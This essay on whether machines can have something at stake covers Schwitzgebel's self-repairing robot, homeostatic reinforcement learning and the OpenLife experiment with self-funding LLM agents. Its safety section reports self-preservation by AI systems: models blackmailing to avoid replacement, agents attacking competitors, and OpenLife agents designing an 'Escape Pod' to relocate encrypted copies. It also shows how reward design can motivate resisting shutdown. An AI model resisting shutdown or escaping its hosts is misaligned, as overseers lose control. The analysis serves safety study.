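Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it falls apart. When it finds a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans the delivery, rejects anything incompatible, and swaps the parts. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the others until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks. To answer the objection that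 a cell renews itself continuously, Schwitzgebel imagines the robot in acid that keeps eating away its coating, which it renews from a bag of lacquer.

Schwitzgebel anticipates the objection that a human body maintains itself at several levels, as cells, organs and a whole, while the robot does so at only one. He replies that autopoiesis does not require several levels. He is right, because a free-living bacterium has only one level and is the theory's clearest example. But the proposal for AI requires nested units, and the robot is a single self-maintaining whole made of ordinary modules. Schwitzgebel suggests that engineers could give its subsystems the same abilities, or that several robots could form a group that recruits and ejects members.

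The spare parts are a more serious problem. Schwitzgebel points out that people also need supplies from outside, since the body cannot make vitamins or certain amino acids. He adds that the robot could receive a leg in three pieces and join them itself.

*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives a useful test of this. An organism may take its raw materials from outside, but it must make all its essential catalysts itself. The human body passes even though it needs vitamins such as niacin, because its own enzymes build the niacin into a larger molecule that many reactions need. The robot's processors, which detect faults and order parts, come finished from a factory. Joining three pieces of a leg is a small step towards production, but a robot that depends on an outside chip factory is still not closed in Rosen's sense.

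If the suppliers of finished parts closed but raw materials kept arriving, a bacterium in a dish of sugar and salts would carry on, because it never had such suppliers. The robot would last only until its last processor failed. It is therefore close to a self-maintaining unit but is not autopoietic. To make it autopoietic, an engineer would have to include the chip factory, the machines that repair the factory, and the mines. With today's technology, the smallest autopoietic machine might be an entire industrial economy run by robots.

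But the enactive argument may not need full self-production. The robot is precarious because it falls apart without its own activity, and adaptive because it acts before its battery is empty. If being precarious and adaptive is enough to have something at stake, then the robot has something at stake.

### Rewarding an agent for staying in balance

Nobody has built Schwitzgebel's robot, but researchers have trained simulated agents to regulate themselves. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed one method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, to explain animal behaviour. In this method, the reward depends on the agent's internal state instead of on an outcome such as scoring a point.

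The designer gives the agent some internal variables, such as energy and temperature, and a set point for each. The drive, D, is the distance between the agent's current state and the set points. With two variables, a simple version is

D = √[(energy − set point)² + (temperature − set point)²]

The reward for each step is the reduction in that distance:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot is 3 units short of energy and 4 degrees too hot, so its distance from its set points is D = √(9 + 16) = 5. If it cools down completely, D falls to 3 and the reward is 2. If it recharges by 3 units, D falls to 4 and the reward is 1, so it does better to cool down first. If it is already at both set points and takes on 3 more units of energy, the reward is −3. The same recharge can be good or bad depending on the robot's state, much as food can be for an animal.

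Learning programs usually discount later rewards by multiplying each by a further factor γ, slightly below 1. Adding up the rewards from now on gives a simple result:

total reward = D(now) − (weighted average of all future values of D)

The agent therefore gets the highest total reward by staying as close to its set points as possible for as long as it runs. In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and colleagues scaled the method up with deep neural networks. They compared several reward formulas and found that rewarding reductions in drive worked best. The trained agents behaved differently depending on their internal states.

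Such an agent is adaptive, because it corrects itself before its variables reach dangerous levels. But its variables are only numbers in a simulation. The designer chose the set points and could replace "energy" with the number of red squares in view without changing the mathematics. The network's weights would remain intact if the energy fell to zero. The 1974 cell maintains its own structure within its simulated world but does not anticipate danger, so neither system meets both of Di Paolo's requirements.

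### OpenLife

A system that uses real money to stay running comes closer to having something at stake. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents based on large language models on the open internet for about twelve weeks, starting in spring 2026. Two agents used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model on a local computer. None of the agents had an assigned task.

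A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so the researchers surrounded each model with programs that stored memories, checked messages, suggested possible actions and reviewed past ones. Each agent also wrote files describing who it was and how it should act. The system loaded these files each time the agent started up, so the agent could change its future behaviour by editing them.

Every call to the model cost money. The researchers set a starting balance of $600 and treated running out as death. They recorded about 10,500 Discord messages and about 70,000 turns of activity, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. They also measured how easily a program could tell the agents apart by their writing.

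One agent, sami, at first had to wake every five minutes. Dozens of wake-ups a night used most of its daily budget, and each time it had to read its diary to find out who it was. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami chose its name and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to its next version.

The agents tried to earn money by publishing many posts, but got little response, and one critic called the posts "slop". They moved to better-suited platforms and put more effort into relationships. One agent, liv, accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact.

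None of the agents earned enough to keep going on the starting balance, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own initiative came later, on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of sami's essays.

The agents also acted unprompted more often, but this finding is hard to interpret. Their underlying software came with instructions to act as a personal assistant and not to pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged on its own from what the new wording suggested. The agents could also find out about the project, and several discussed it.

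Differences in what the agents wrote without prompting grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, but the agents remained hard to tell apart in conversation. The measure compares the topics they wrote about, so it shows that their interests diverged but not that they had stable personalities.

OpenLife is a good test of whether capable models can support themselves, and so far they cannot. Masumori and colleagues observed that models that competently solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to survive. Part of the trouble was external, since websites block automated users with phone checks and puzzles that only people should pass.

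The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own. The researchers set the rule about the balance and changed it when the agents failed to meet it. If an agent had run out of money, its files would have stayed intact and it could have been restarted. Each agent makes and maintains its own memories and self-descriptions, but outside companies make the models and run the computers. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have achieved autopoiesis or closure.

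### The safety cost of self-preservation

A system built to keep itself going has a reason to resist being switched off, but the strength of that reason depends on details the designer controls. Suppose switching off the homeostatic agent ends its rewards, so that its future total is zero. If it stays on, its total is its present distance from the set points minus its average future distance. An agent at a distance of 5 that expects to average 1 gains 4 by staying on. One already at its set points that expects to average 1 loses 1, so its reward slightly favors being switched off.

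An engineer who wants the agent to survive could fix this by scoring being off as if the battery were empty, say at a distance of 8. The contented agent then loses 8 if someone switches it off and only 1 if it stays on. This gives it a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off, which makes it harder to control.

Language models sometimes act to preserve themselves even though nobody built them to persist. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents facing scarcity sometimes put their own survival before their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. They also cite tests by Anthropic in which models used blackmail to avoid being replaced. They see these results partly as a sign that the disposition towards self-maintenance already exists and lacks only a suitable place to act on it. That gives anyone who has to control such systems a reason not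 to provide such a place.

The OpenLife researchers saw no agent try to escape its limits or seize resources, though people could halt any agent at any time. They suggest that dependence could keep such agents safe, because an agent that needs budgets, platforms and recognition has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who provide them. But it also has a reason to become less dependent on them. The OpenLife agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group would agree that an agent's host computer had died and then let an encrypted copy of the agent move elsewhere. That is sensible protection against hardware failure, but it would be alarming if a person had switched the host off.

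Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, have drawn a related distinction between tools and self-sustaining systems. The internet automates much human activity, but it cannot maintain itself, and people still do the thinking. A robot economy that repaired itself, built new robots and developed new technology could continue and expand without people. Its builders would have to decide in advance what it should treat as good, or give it a reliable way to work that out, which may require solving very hard problems in philosophy. On this view, managing tools is more like managing other powerful technologies. One objection is that tools, such as automated propaganda, can also corrupt the judgement of the people who are supposed to stay in charge.

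Biologists and engineers disagree about how likely a self-sustaining machine is. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) argues that biological agency is a nearer threat than superintelligence, because intelligence alone does not motivate behaviour, and evolution produced bacteria that seek energy and reproduce long before it produced thought. A machine that could seek energy and reproduce might spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that restrict machines from taking energy directly from their environment, audits of energy use to detect unexpected agency on the internet, and containment plans modelled on those for epidemics.

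Soto and Sonnenschein, whose tissue theory of cancer also stresses organisation, reply in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency. They argue that an organism comes from earlier organisms, makes its own materials, and cannot be separated from those materials as software can from hardware. They also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge the success of the system's actions. If the creator would, they argue, the agency is the creator's. They think the danger comes from the people who design and use AI, and support regulating both.

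Their argument about origins has the same problem as Jaeger's, because a synthetic bacterium would have no parent organism but could still infect someone. Their question about who judges success is better. For OpenLife the answer is mixed, since the agents chose their own projects but the researchers decided what counted as death. But a system can resist being switched off whether its goal of survival is its own or came from its designer, so how likely true agency is matters less to safety than either side suggests.

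Hossaini's proposed standard also targets the wrong resource for this kind of system. A rule against harvesting energy would cover a solar-powered garden light but miss the OpenLife agents, which needed money to keep running. An audit of electricity would probably miss them too, because their models ran mostly in data centres alongside other people's models. Auditing payments would work better, because the budget logs recorded every call that each agent paid for.
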